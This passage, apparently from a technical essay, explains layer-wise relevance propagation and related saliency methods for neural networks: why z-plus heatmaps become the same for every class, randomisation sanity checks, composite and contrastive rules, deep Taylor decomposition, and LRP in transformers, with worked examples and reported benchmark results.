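At x = (1, 1), both neurons are active and both logits are 10. Under z-plus, the relevances of the two pixels are 9 and 1 for class A, but 1 and 9 for class B. The heatmaps are reversed even though the masks are the same and every pixel receives relevance in both cases. Gu and colleagues concede that the values may differ slightly between classes, but identical masks don't guarantee that the difference is small.

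The z rule is further evidence against their explanation. It uses the same masks and switches as z-plus, but its heatmaps are more sensitive to the class. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) measured this difference, rejected that explanation, and proposed another.

### What happens when relevance is always positive

One step of the z-plus rule multiplies the relevances of a layer by a table of fractions, that is, a matrix. Each row of the matrix shows how one neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below. All the fractions are zero or positive, and each row adds up to 1. As an example, take layers of two neurons, all with the matrix

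[[0.7, 0.3], [0.4, 0.6]]

The first neuron sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second. The second neuron sends 40% and 60%. Let one class start with all its relevance on the first neuron, (1, 0), and another with all of it on the second, (0, 1):

| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
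| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The two classes start with their relevance on different neurons, but after five layers their heatmaps look the same. If the first neuron of a layer holds a share p of the relevance, the first neuron below receives 0.7p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p. The difference between the classes therefore shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer, and after five layers it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. With other fractions, each layer multiplies the difference by the gap between the fractions that the two neurons send to the first neuron below. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between the classes never grows. It keeps its size only if each neuron sends all its relevance to a different neuron below.

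The product of the five matrices has almost identical rows, (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). A rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row, turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change only the overall size and common sign of the relevances. Scaling the heatmap for display then discards the size.

Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. In their geometric explanation, the columns of the first matrix are vectors with no negative coordinates, and they span a cone. Each further multiplication combines these vectors with non-negative weights, so the results stay inside the cone, which narrows towards a single direction.

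The theorem doesn't establish how close a real network comes to this limit, since a network has a limited number of layers and the matrices depend on the photograph. In simulations by Sixt and colleagues, the products converged exponentially fast. Convergence also depends on the type of layer. A fully connected layer mixes all its inputs, while a convolutional layer mixes only neighbouring positions. If the convolutional filter is a single pixel, the layer mixes no positions, so convergence happens separately at each one.

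Negative entries can prevent the convergence. The rows of the matrix

[[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 1.5]]

also add up to 1, so the rule still conserves relevance. But the numbers in the first column now differ by 2, and the difference between the two classes doubles at every layer. After five layers, the class that started at (1, 0) has relevances of (16.5, −15.5), and the other has (−15.5, 16.5). The heatmaps remain specific to the class, but they now consist of large values that almost cancel. This is the same problem that makes z-rule heatmaps of deep networks so noisy.

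### Measurements by rule and network

Sixt and colleagues used 200 validation images for each of three networks: a small six-layer network for CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny photographs), VGG-16, and ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is a deeper ImageNet classifier with skip connections, which carry values past some layers unchanged.

They first compared the heatmap for the true class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, a score of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images. The score was very close to 1 for z-plus and the other converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest, including the z rule. In one VGG-16 example, they scaled the z-plus heatmaps for "King Charles spaniel" and "Persian cat" to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The sum of the absolute differences (the L1 norm) was 0.000371.

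Another experiment replaced the relevances at an upper layer with random numbers and propagated these downwards. It used five random vectors per image and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting relevances at each layer, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Random numbers don't represent any class, so evidence shared between logits can't explain any agreement between the results, and the experiment tests the propagation rule separately from the score.

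Almost every rule made the random vectors converge. The z-plus rule was among the fastest, with a median similarity above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, although it passes on negative relevance. With α = 5, β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Higher values of α and β can prevent convergence, but Sixt and colleagues report that the heatmaps then become rather noisy.

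Only two of the methods Sixt and colleagues tested did not converge to nearly the same heatmap for different classes. These were the z rule, which in these networks gives the input multiplied by the gradient, and DeepLIFT, which propagates the difference between a network's activations for the actual image and for a reference image. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights transfer relevance between the two. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange as a check, the altered method converged too.

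These results show that the propagation rule is at fault. The fault was easy to overlook partly because ImageNet photographs usually have one labelled object, so a heatmap that covers the object looks right for the predicted class. Only someone who also computes the heatmap for a different class sees that it covers the same object.

### Randomising the weights

A related test changes the network instead of the class. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argued that replacing a trained network's learned weights with random ones should change the explanation. They randomised the top layer, then the next one as well, and so on down to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers and left the others unchanged.

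The gradient heatmap changed clearly, and so did the one from Grad-CAM, which locates important regions from the last convolutional layer. The heatmap from guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, did not change. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation's heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that needs no network or training data.

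Multiplying the input by the gradient produced a heatmap in which the outline of a junco, a small bird, remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. This happened because the photograph of the bird is itself one of the two factors in the product. The ranking of the pixels by absolute relevance also stayed similar. But with the signs included, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

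In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false ones. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so it can't have learned what each class of digit looks like. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a digit's strokes as positive evidence. Someone who saw only this heatmap could easily mistake it for a sensible explanation.

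Adebayo and colleagues covered LRP only through the equivalence between the epsilon rule and the input multiplied by the gradient, so they did not test z-plus. Sixt and colleagues tested z-plus on VGG-16 and found an SSIM close to 1 even after randomising convolutional layers. Randomising only the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole heatmap. This fits the rank-one account, in which the last layer controls little more than one common factor. Sixt and colleagues also found that a programming error in the original study had kept the heatmaps of guided backpropagation identical further down the network than they should have been.

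Binder, Weber and colleagues replied to both papers in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). The group includes five of the six researchers who introduced LRP in 2015. They accept that changing a network's parameters should change its explanations, but they object to ranking explanation methods by how much the heatmap changes.

Binder and colleagues give two reasons why two tests of heatmap methods conflict. In the first test, they replaced the 30 most relevant regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient on this test, but the gradient does better on the second, which randomises the model's weights.

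SSIM is low when two heatmaps don't vary together, so noise lowers it. A method that returned new random numbers each time would get an excellent score without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage.

The other reason is that a network with random upper layers still has much in common with the original. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. If one group of neurons is at least 10 times as active as another group of the same size, the paper's theorem implies at most about a 3% chance that random weights let the weaker group's contribution exceed a positive contribution from the stronger group. In ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the skip connections preserved so much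 that the logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated. When so much is preserved, a faithful heatmap should change only a little.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap, but cannot rank the methods that pass. That conclusion is well supported, but it doesn't defend using the z-plus rule in every layer. Comparing the heatmaps for two classes involves no randomisation, so neither skip connections nor surviving activations in a partly randomised network can explain why the heatmaps agree. Binder and colleagues' own demonstrations on VGG-16 also used a mixture of rules, with the z rule in the fully connected layers. The blurring test gives higher scores to heatmaps that cover the object, which the z-plus heatmaps of the zebra and the elephant did for both classes.

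Other studies of the test partly support each side. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed on images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT and all the methods it tested that leave the gradient computation unmodified respond to randomised parameters, much as Sixt and colleagues had found.

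### Different rules in different layers

By 2019, many users of LRP had switched from applying one rule to the whole network to combining rules by depth. Much as Samek and colleagues recommend, they used z or epsilon near the output and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. Near the input, they often added the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, observed that this practice had spread because the heatmaps looked better, and set out to measure the improvement.

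In a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, VGG-16 heatmaps made with a single rule marked mostly the same areas for both animals. The composite heatmaps instead showed positive relevance on the animal in question and negative relevance where the evidence contradicted the class. The network could tell the two animals apart even though each of its training images had only one label.

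For a larger comparison, Kohlbrenner and colleagues calculated how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object:

μ = relevance inside the box / relevance in the whole image

A second score, μ_w, is μ times the ratio of the image's area to the box's area, which gives more weight to small objects. If an object's box fills a quarter of the image and receives all the relevance, μ is 1 and μ_w is 4. A heatmap that spreads its relevance evenly over the image always has a μ_w of 1.

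They computed both scores for VGG-16 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and for CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC. PASCAL photographs can have labels for several kinds of object, so a heatmap that marks everything in the picture loses points there. These are the averages for some of the settings:

| Rules | PASCAL VOC, μ | PASCAL VOC, μ_w | ImageNet, μ | ImageNet, μ_w |
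|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 | 1.000 |
| z everywhere | 0.480 | 2.128 | 0.632 | 1.347 |
| z-plus everywhere | 0.403 | 1.486 | 0.699 | 1.609 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 2.664 | 0.690 | 1.704 |
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 0.532 | 2.716 | 0.714 | 1.902 |

On PASCAL VOC, the composite with α = 1 raised the share of relevance inside the box from 40% under uniform z-plus to 54%. The gain on ImageNet was much smaller, and by the unweighted score the composite was slightly worse than uniform z-plus. This would be expected if the main weakness of z-plus is its insensitivity to the class, because marking every object barely lowers the score when the image contains only one. The z rule scored higher than z-plus on PASCAL VOC but lower on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its weak ImageNet result to the greater depth of VGG-16, which makes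 the gradient noisier.

The scores assume that the networks rely on the object itself. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with average colours, and covering the object consistently lowered the logit more. A good score still only means that the relevance is on the right object. It can show that a heatmap for "zebra" marks the zebra and not the elephant, but it can't show whether a heatmap marks the details that separate two breeds of cat, because the bounding box would be the same for either breed.

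Sixt and colleagues found that composite rules still limit how heatmaps can differ between classes. On VGG-16, random vectors propagated backward stayed distinct in the fully connected layers, which used the z rule, but began to converge once they reached layers that used the alpha-beta rule. The upper layers could therefore strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but couldn't bring out different details within a region. On ResNet-50, the vectors converged across the whole image despite the composite rules. This network has only one fully connected layer, and its last convolutional layers work on a 7 by 7 grid, small enough for a few 3 by 3 filters to mix.

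The two sets of results agree better than the papers' tone suggests. When the composite applies the z rule to several upper layers, as in VGG-16, it can indicate which object supports a class. But if the feature that decides between two classes is a small detail on that object, the lower layers may still give it much the same relative weight for both.

### Recent practice and research

Researchers now commonly recommend composite rules. Sarpong and Commey describe them as empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), an earlier paper by Gibaru and Nyiri, reports that users normally combine several rules to get the best results on images. However, *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) still uses the older set-up, applying z-plus to every layer except the first, which Gu and colleagues had criticised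 seven years earlier.

Researchers also still use the randomisation test, sometimes drawing stronger conclusions than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the layers of an image classifier step by step and finds that its heatmaps change a great deal. The paper takes this as a sign that the model really uses the marked regions. The change shows that the heatmaps depend on the weights, but a heatmap of random noise would change too, as Binder and colleagues pointed out.

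Even when two heatmaps differ between classes, part of the difference may come from the size of the objects. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examines aerial and satellite images that show several kinds of land together, such as a town among fields. The relevance for each class has to add up to that class's score. A score of 10 spread evenly over 100 pixels gives each pixel 0.1, but the same score spread over 1,000 pixels gives each 0.01. If the two classes had equal scores, a small town would therefore look much brighter than large fields on a common colour scale.

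Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, object that the rank-one account covers z-plus but not guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps behave very similarly. Their own explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. Suppose the weights of eight neurons point in evenly spaced directions, and the input points east. Only the neurons pointing east, north-east and south-east are active. Their weights add up to an arrow that also points east, so the sum reproduces the input. Negative signals in the backward pass would turn the arrow away from east, but both methods remove them.

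Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough neurons, such a rule approximately returns the input image. This would explain why the heatmaps look meaningful to people and change little when the weights are randomised. It is compatible with the rank-one account, which implies that the heatmaps for all classes become alike but doesn't determine what they look like. The proof doesn't cover deep trained networks, for which Zheng and colleagues rely on experiments. They conclude that these heatmaps show the input information that a network uses for its decision, and not a score for each pixel. On that reading, there is no particular reason to expect a heatmap for "zebra" to leave out the elephant.

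In 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rules differ on VGG-16 in several properties, including how much their heatmaps depend on the class. The z rule was the least stable of those they compared. Random changes to the input with a standard deviation of 0.00001 altered its heatmaps by 1.5%, compared with 0.06% to 0.11% for the other rules.

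## Explaining the difference between two classes

Alongside LRP, Bach and colleagues proposed the Taylor expansion mentioned in the first section, which is tied directly to the class boundary. It compares the image x with a second input x₀, the root point, at which the classifier's output f is zero and its uncertainty greatest. The expansion approximates f from its value and slopes at x₀ and so divides the output among the pixels:

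f(x) ≈ Σ f′(d) · (x(d) − x₀(d)), with the sum running over every pixel d

Here f′(d) is the slope of f with respect to pixel d at the root point. A pixel's relevance is this slope times the difference between the pixel's actual value and its value at the root.

The approximation gets worse with distance, so the root should be close to the image x. To find one, Bach and colleagues suggest taking images from the other side of the boundary and searching the straight line between each of them and x for the point where f changes sign. They advise against following the slopes at x, which sensitivity analysis uses, because the direction in which the output changes fastest near x may lead to a distant part of the boundary or to a local optimum on the same side.

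For a classifier that answers yes or no, the root points form the class boundary. If the output is a probability, Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 from it. With two classes, this also puts zero at the boundary. With three classes, probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 are a tie between the first two, but the score for the first is −0.1, not zero.

A single logit has the same problem, as the earlier example with A = 5x₁ + x₂ and B = 5x₁ − x₂ shows. The root of A nearest to x = (1, 1) is about (−0.15, 0.77), and the expansion gives x₁ a relevance of 5.77 and x₂ a relevance of 0.23. But B is −1.54 at this root, so the classifier still predicts A, with a probability of 82%. If f is instead the difference A − B = 2x₂, the nearest root is (1, 0), where the classes tie. The expansion then assigns all of A's lead of 2 to x₂, the only input that affects which class wins, and none to x₁.

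### Deep Taylor decomposition

Finding a useful root for a whole deep network is difficult. A change too small to see can alter the network's answer, so the nearest root may look just like the original image. The search may also fail, and the gradients are noisy. In 2017, members of the group behind LRP therefore proposed deep Taylor decomposition, which applies the expansion to one neuron at a time. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) explains the method step by step and then examines its assumptions.

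The relevance of the output neuron is the logit. For each neuron below it, the method looks for input values at which that neuron's weighted sum is zero. It starts from the actual values x and moves in a direction v until it reaches such a point. If the neuron has weights w and relevance R, its input i then receives

wᵢvᵢ / (Σ wₖvₖ) · R, with the sum running over all inputs k

Different directions lead to different roots and so to different propagation rules. The neuron h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) from the first section has a value of 2 at x = (1, 1). If its relevance is also 2, three possible directions give these results:

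| Direction from (1, 1) | Root point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Propagation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards zero in both inputs | (0, 0) | 3 | −1 | z |
| Only in inputs with positive weights | (0.33, 1) | 2 | 0 | z-plus |
| Shortest path | (0.4, 1.2) | 1.8 | 0.2 | w² |

The neuron's sum is zero at all three points, but two classes need not tie there. The root point used in 2015 was on the class boundary, at least for a yes/no classifier, whereas in deep Taylor decomposition it is only a point where one neuron switches off.

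Extending the rules from one layer to many requires the further assumption that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. Gu and colleagues had already objected to a stricter version, that relevance equals activation, because it holds only at the last layer. They also proved that keeping the higher-order terms of the expansion leads to the same rules, so approximation error can't explain why the heatmaps of different classes are alike.

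A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, each with constant slopes. Sixt and Landgraf's main objection is that the expansion is reliable only if the root lies in the same region as the input, and these regions can be tiny in a deep network. They prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the permitted region.

They then distinguish two cases. If the root points stay fixed within a region, the result is essentially the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root, which is close to the noisy explanation that the theory was supposed to improve on. If the root points vary with the input, the formula also includes their derivatives, and a suitable choice of roots can justify any heatmap.

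Sixt and Landgraf tested whether the usual rules choose root points in the right regions by computing roots for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network. A root in the right region must have the same gradient as the input. Every rule they tried produced some roots that failed this test, and for one rule only 38.7% passed. The network was untrained, but they argue that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The theory is therefore no longer a reason to trust z-plus or gamma heatmaps, though the result doesn't show that the heatmaps are wrong.

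Their last experiment used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them. Other researchers had reported that z-plus heatmaps mark the object a question is about. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network to an accuracy of 93.5% and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The relevance moved to other objects when they changed the question, but the heatmap looked the same when they explained a wrong answer to the same question.

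The network combines the question with every pair of image locations, so a new question changes which neurons are active in the forward pass. A different answer changes only the starting point of the backward pass, and the z-plus rule loses that information as it propagates relevance back to the input. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without showing any evidence for "sphere" over "cube".

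### Contrastive LRP

Gu and colleagues responded to the nearly identical heatmaps of different classes with contrastive LRP, which subtracts one heatmap from another. It works as follows for a target class t:

1. Propagate the logit s(t) from the output neuron of t, as in ordinary LRP, to get the heatmap R.
2. Divide the same amount s(t) equally among the output neurons of all other classes and propagate it from there, to get a second heatmap R′.
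3. Subtract R′ from R and replace every negative result with zero.

An alternative version changes the second step by flipping the sign of all the last-layer weights that lead to t and propagating s(t) through the flipped weights. In both versions the two heatmaps start from the same total, so they need no rescaling before the subtraction. An earlier contrastive method did rescale its heatmaps, and Gu and colleagues point out that a single noisy pixel could then determine the scale.

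In the two-logit example, ordinary LRP for A gives x₁ a relevance of 5 and x₂ a relevance of 1. The only other class is B, whose logit of 4 consists of 5 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. Propagating A's score of 6 back from B's logit under the z rule gives x₁ (5/4) · 6 = 7.5 and x₂ (−1/4) · 6 = −1.5. Subtracting these values from the ordinary relevances gives (−2.5, 2.5). Removing the negative value leaves (0, 2.5), so the heatmap marks only x₂, the boundary cue.

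This success depends partly on the choice of target. If the target is B, ordinary LRP gives (5, −1). Propagating B's score of 4 from A gives (3.33, 0.67). The difference is (1.67, −1.67), so the final heatmap is (1.67, 0). In this heatmap, x₁ appears as evidence for B over A, although it adds the same amount to both logits.

This happens because both logits are scaled to the same starting score. The input x₁ contributes 5 to each logit, but that is five sixths of A's logit and five quarters of B's, so the two contributions no longer cancel after scaling. The remainder is negative for target A, so the third step removes it, but positive for target B, so it stays in the heatmap.

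The version with flipped weights doesn't use B's weights. Flipping A's weights turns contributions of 5 and 1 into −5 and −1, which are still five sixths and one sixth of their sum. The two heatmaps are therefore identical under the z rule, and subtracting one from the other leaves nothing. Flipping does have an effect when the last layer has weights of both signs and the rule is z-plus, as in Gu and colleagues' experiments. The second heatmap then shows what counted against the target class.

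### Results on photographs

In the photograph of a zebra and an elephant, both contrastive versions marked only the animal whose class was being explained. Gu and colleagues used z-plus in nearly every layer, so the rule can't have removed all the class information before it reached the pixels. In the earlier two-neuron example, a difference of 0.002 remained after five layers. A difference that small is invisible in either heatmap alone, but subtracting one heatmap from the other isolates it, and scaling the result makes it bright.

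Gu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 50,000 ImageNet photographs using the pointing game. In the original version, a heatmap scores a hit if its strongest pixel lies inside the box around the labelled object. Always pointing at the centre of the photograph does surprisingly well by this measure, so they instead took the strongest pixels that together made up a set percentage of the heatmap's total and checked whether all of them lay inside the box. Contrastive LRP was consistently much more accurate than ordinary LRP on both AlexNet and VGG-16.

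Gu and colleagues also ran the patch test from the previous section on the contrastive heatmaps. The activation for the true class fell by these amounts:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, flipped weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

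Contrastive LRP improved on ordinary LRP in both networks, though only slightly in VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best in VGG-16, although its heatmaps barely depend on the class. A method can evidently do well on this test by finding any important part of the main object, so the small gain is weak evidence that contrastive LRP finds what separates two classes.

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that similar classes still get similar heatmaps, and leave finer distinctions to future work. This may be because the method divides the penalty among all the other classes, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each receives only 1/999 of it. Suppose A and B are two breeds of dog and none of the other 998 classes uses x₁ or x₂. The contrastive heatmap for A would then be about (4.99, 1.00), almost the same as the ordinary one. Subtracting an average over the other classes removes the background and the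 elephant, but removes little of the fur that only a few classes share.

### Weighting the rivals by their probability

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, replaced the equal penalties with unequal ones. Their method starts from the slopes of the target's softmax probability p(t) with respect to each logit:

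relevance of t = p(t) · (1 − p(t))

relevance of any other class n = −p(t) · p(n)

These values add up to zero. LRP propagates them to the pixels, and the last step again removes negative results. If the target has a probability of 60% and one rival has 30%, the target starts with 0.24 and the rival with −0.18, so the rival receives three quarters of the penalty regardless of how many other classes there are.

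With two classes, the method gives the same heatmap as the first version of contrastive LRP, apart from its scale. In the example, A starts with a relevance of 0.105 and B with −0.105, and the result is (0, 0.044). For the same reason, the method also marks x₁ when the target is B.

Iwana and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16. In a photograph of a spider's web, the heatmap for "spider web" almost entirely left out the spider. They also saw an advantage over contrastive LRP when the target was similar to many other ImageNet classes, such as one of its roughly 60 kinds of bird. The method did poorly when the target filled the whole image or was an insignificant part of it.

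In their most useful test for this question, they explained the class with the second-highest probability. They covered the patch that each method rated most relevant to that class and measured the change in the class's softmax probability, which also depends on the rival logits. Covering the patch chosen by their method reduced the probability more than covering the patch chosen by any other method, at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Covering the patch chosen by ordinary LRP increased the probability. This suggests that LRP had highlighted evidence for the first class, even though it was used to explain the second.

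This result is better evidence of contrast than a test of the predicted class alone. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, slightly outperformed contrastive LRP for the true class with patches of 5 pixels or more, but did worse for the second class. However, the second class is often a different object in the same photograph, and pointing to a guitar instead of a banjo is easier than finding the marking that distinguishes two kinds of bird.

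### Propagating the difference itself

A user who has chosen two classes can add an output neuron D = A − B, which avoids both the equal penalties and the mismatch in scale. Its weights are A's last-layer weights minus B's. In the two-logit example they are 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so D is 2, and every conserving rule without biases assigns all of it to x₂. If B is the target, D = B − A is −2, and x₂ receives −2 as evidence against B.

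Under z-plus, the heatmap for A is (5, 1), and the heatmap for B is (4, 0) because only x₁ contributes positively to B. Subtracting the heatmaps gives (1, 1), which assigns half of A's lead to x₁, even though x₁ has no effect on that lead. Subtracting the weights before applying z-plus avoids this because it removes the shared part, which the rule would otherwise treat differently for each class.

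The last-layer edit from the first section also leaves the heatmap for D unchanged, because adding the same numbers to the weights of every class does not change the weights of D.

Explaining the difference between two class scores changes only the score being explained. In a deep network, using the z-plus rule in the lower layers can still obscure which features separate the two classes, and a gap encoded as zero in the input still receives no relevance. The user also has to choose which class to compare against.

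### Starting from the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, build explanations called boundary attributions, which combine the normal vectors of boundaries near an image. At each point on a smooth boundary, the normal vector is perpendicular to the boundary, and a small step along it changes one class's lead over the other most quickly. For A and B in the example, the normal vector points along x₂ only, whereas the gradient of A's logit is (5, 1), which points mostly along x₁.

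The proposal came from a question about adversarially robust networks, which resist small input changes designed to cause errors. Their gradient heatmaps tend to be sharper and more concentrated on the labelled object. Wang and colleagues explain this by the networks' smoother boundaries, which bring the gradient at the image closer to the normal vectors of nearby boundaries. They report that boundary attributions also produce sharper, more concentrated heatmaps for ordinary networks.

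A sharper heatmap is easier to read but doesn't necessarily explain the decision more accurately. The stronger argument for the method is geometric. The normal vector at the decision boundary describes how the difference between the two classes' logits changes there, and the part the logits share cancels. In an ordinary network, however, a tiny, invisible change to the input may be enough to reach the nearest boundary, and such changes also make Taylor roots hard to interpret.

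The nearest boundary may not involve the runner-up either. If we add the constant logit C = 3 from the first section to the example, the boundary between A and B is at a distance of 1 from (1, 1), but the boundary between A and C is only 0.59 away. The normal vector of this closer boundary is (5, 1), which makes x₁ the more important input. This correctly describes how the smallest change would alter the answer, but it doesn't explain why A beat B.

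### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the original that the classifier assigns to another class. Sixt and Landgraf recommend counterfactual images as one of several alternatives to deep Taylor decomposition because they directly address how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. They mention two ways to produce such images. An invertible network turns an image into internal values that it can convert back exactly, so changing those values yields a new image. A conditional generative model is trained to produce images with a requested property, such as a different prediction by the classifier.

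A heatmap shows which parts of an image are relevant to a decision, but not how changing them would alter it. If it marks a gull's legs, the reader can't tell whether their colour, length or posture matters. A counterfactual that turns the pink legs yellow and keeps everything else the same would show that colour can change the decision. Counterfactuals can also change several pixels together or fill in a missing stroke. Pertinent negatives are a restricted form of counterfactual that allows only additions.

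Running the altered image through the classifier confirms that the complete change is enough to produce the new prediction, but not that every part of it was necessary. If the generator also replaces the harbour wall with a beach, the reader has to undo the changes one at a time to find out which mattered. A generator trained on photographs in which yellow legs and harbours occur together may well change both, even if the classifier uses only one. A different change might also have produced the same prediction.

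### LRP in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain a kind of operation that is new for LRP. Their attention layers compare each token with the others, convert the results into weights with a softmax, and use these weights to average the value vectors, which carry the tokens' information. The averaging step multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights.

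One variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. AttnLRP, published in 2024, divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the value vectors. The attention weights' half goes back through the softmax, where the rule multiplies each input by its gradient. It then continues to the queries and keys that determined the weights.

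*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared these variants on subject–verb agreement. In "The drawings on the wall are old", the plural "drawings" requires "are" instead of "is", but the rest of the sentence may support both verb forms equally. Arras and colleagues therefore explained the difference score D, here the logit of the verb form the model predicted minus the logit of the same verb with the opposite number.

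Their data consisted of about 29,000 natural sentences in which a grammar parser had identified the subject. They checked whether one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject, and what share of the positive relevance fell on it. ALTI-Logit, a rival method, traces the logit through the attention blocks and the connections that bypass them. These are the results for the smaller model of each family, counting only sentences in which it chose the correct verb:

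| Method | BERT, top two | BERT, share | GPT-2, top two | GPT-2, share | Llama 3.2, top two | Llama 3.2, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.342 | 0.690 | 0.288 |
| LRP, constant attention | 0.688 | 0.208 | 0.738 | 0.367 | 0.690 | 0.221 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.260 | 0.705 | 0.318 | 0.884 | 0.387 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.245 | 0.592 | 0.255 | 0.283 | 0.151 |
| Random | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.241 | 0.127 |

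AttnLRP did best on Llama, but ordinary LRP beat it on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the ranking depends on the model family. Even in AttnLRP's best result, more than 60% of the positive relevance fell outside the subject.

That relevance isn't necessarily an error. The annotation marks the word that determines the verb's number in English grammar, but a model might also rely on "these" before the noun, or on a second verb that agrees with the same subject. The high scores show that LRP can often find the grammatical cue when it is used to explain a suitable difference. Arras and colleagues didn't run the same test on single logits, so their results don't show how much explaining a difference helped.

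*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out as its standard, which doesn't rely on human annotation. Leave-one-out removes one input at a time and records how much the score falls. Its results depend only on the network's outputs, whereas LRP's also depend on the steps the network uses to compute them.

Layer-wise relevance propagation can assign different relevances to the same inputs in two networks that compute the same function. An example is y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that y is 24. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, x₃ receives 12 units of relevance and the product x₁x₂ receives the other 12, which are split equally between x₁ and x₂. The relevances of the three inputs are then (6, 6, 12). If a network computes x₁(x₂x₃), they are (12, 6, 6). The most relevant input is x₃ in one network and x₁ in the other,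 although the function and its gradients are the same. Leave-one-out treats all three inputs alike, because setting any of them to zero lowers y by 24.

The same thing happened in a small attention network without softmax that You and colleagues trained on MNIST digits. Two versions with the same weights but a different order of multiplication produced AttnLRP heatmaps with a correlation of 0.79. Neither version's heatmaps agreed with leave-one-out (correlations of 0.07 and −0.07). Standard transformers have a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents simple reordering, and the experiment doesn't show how often this problem arises in practice.

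You et al. then tested BERT on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On short reviews from the SST collection, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews from IMDB, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25, respectively. The researchers attribute much of the gap to the softmax step, partly because softmax produces equal, non-zero attention weights even when its inputs contain no evidence. Skipping that step helped most in the middle and later layers.

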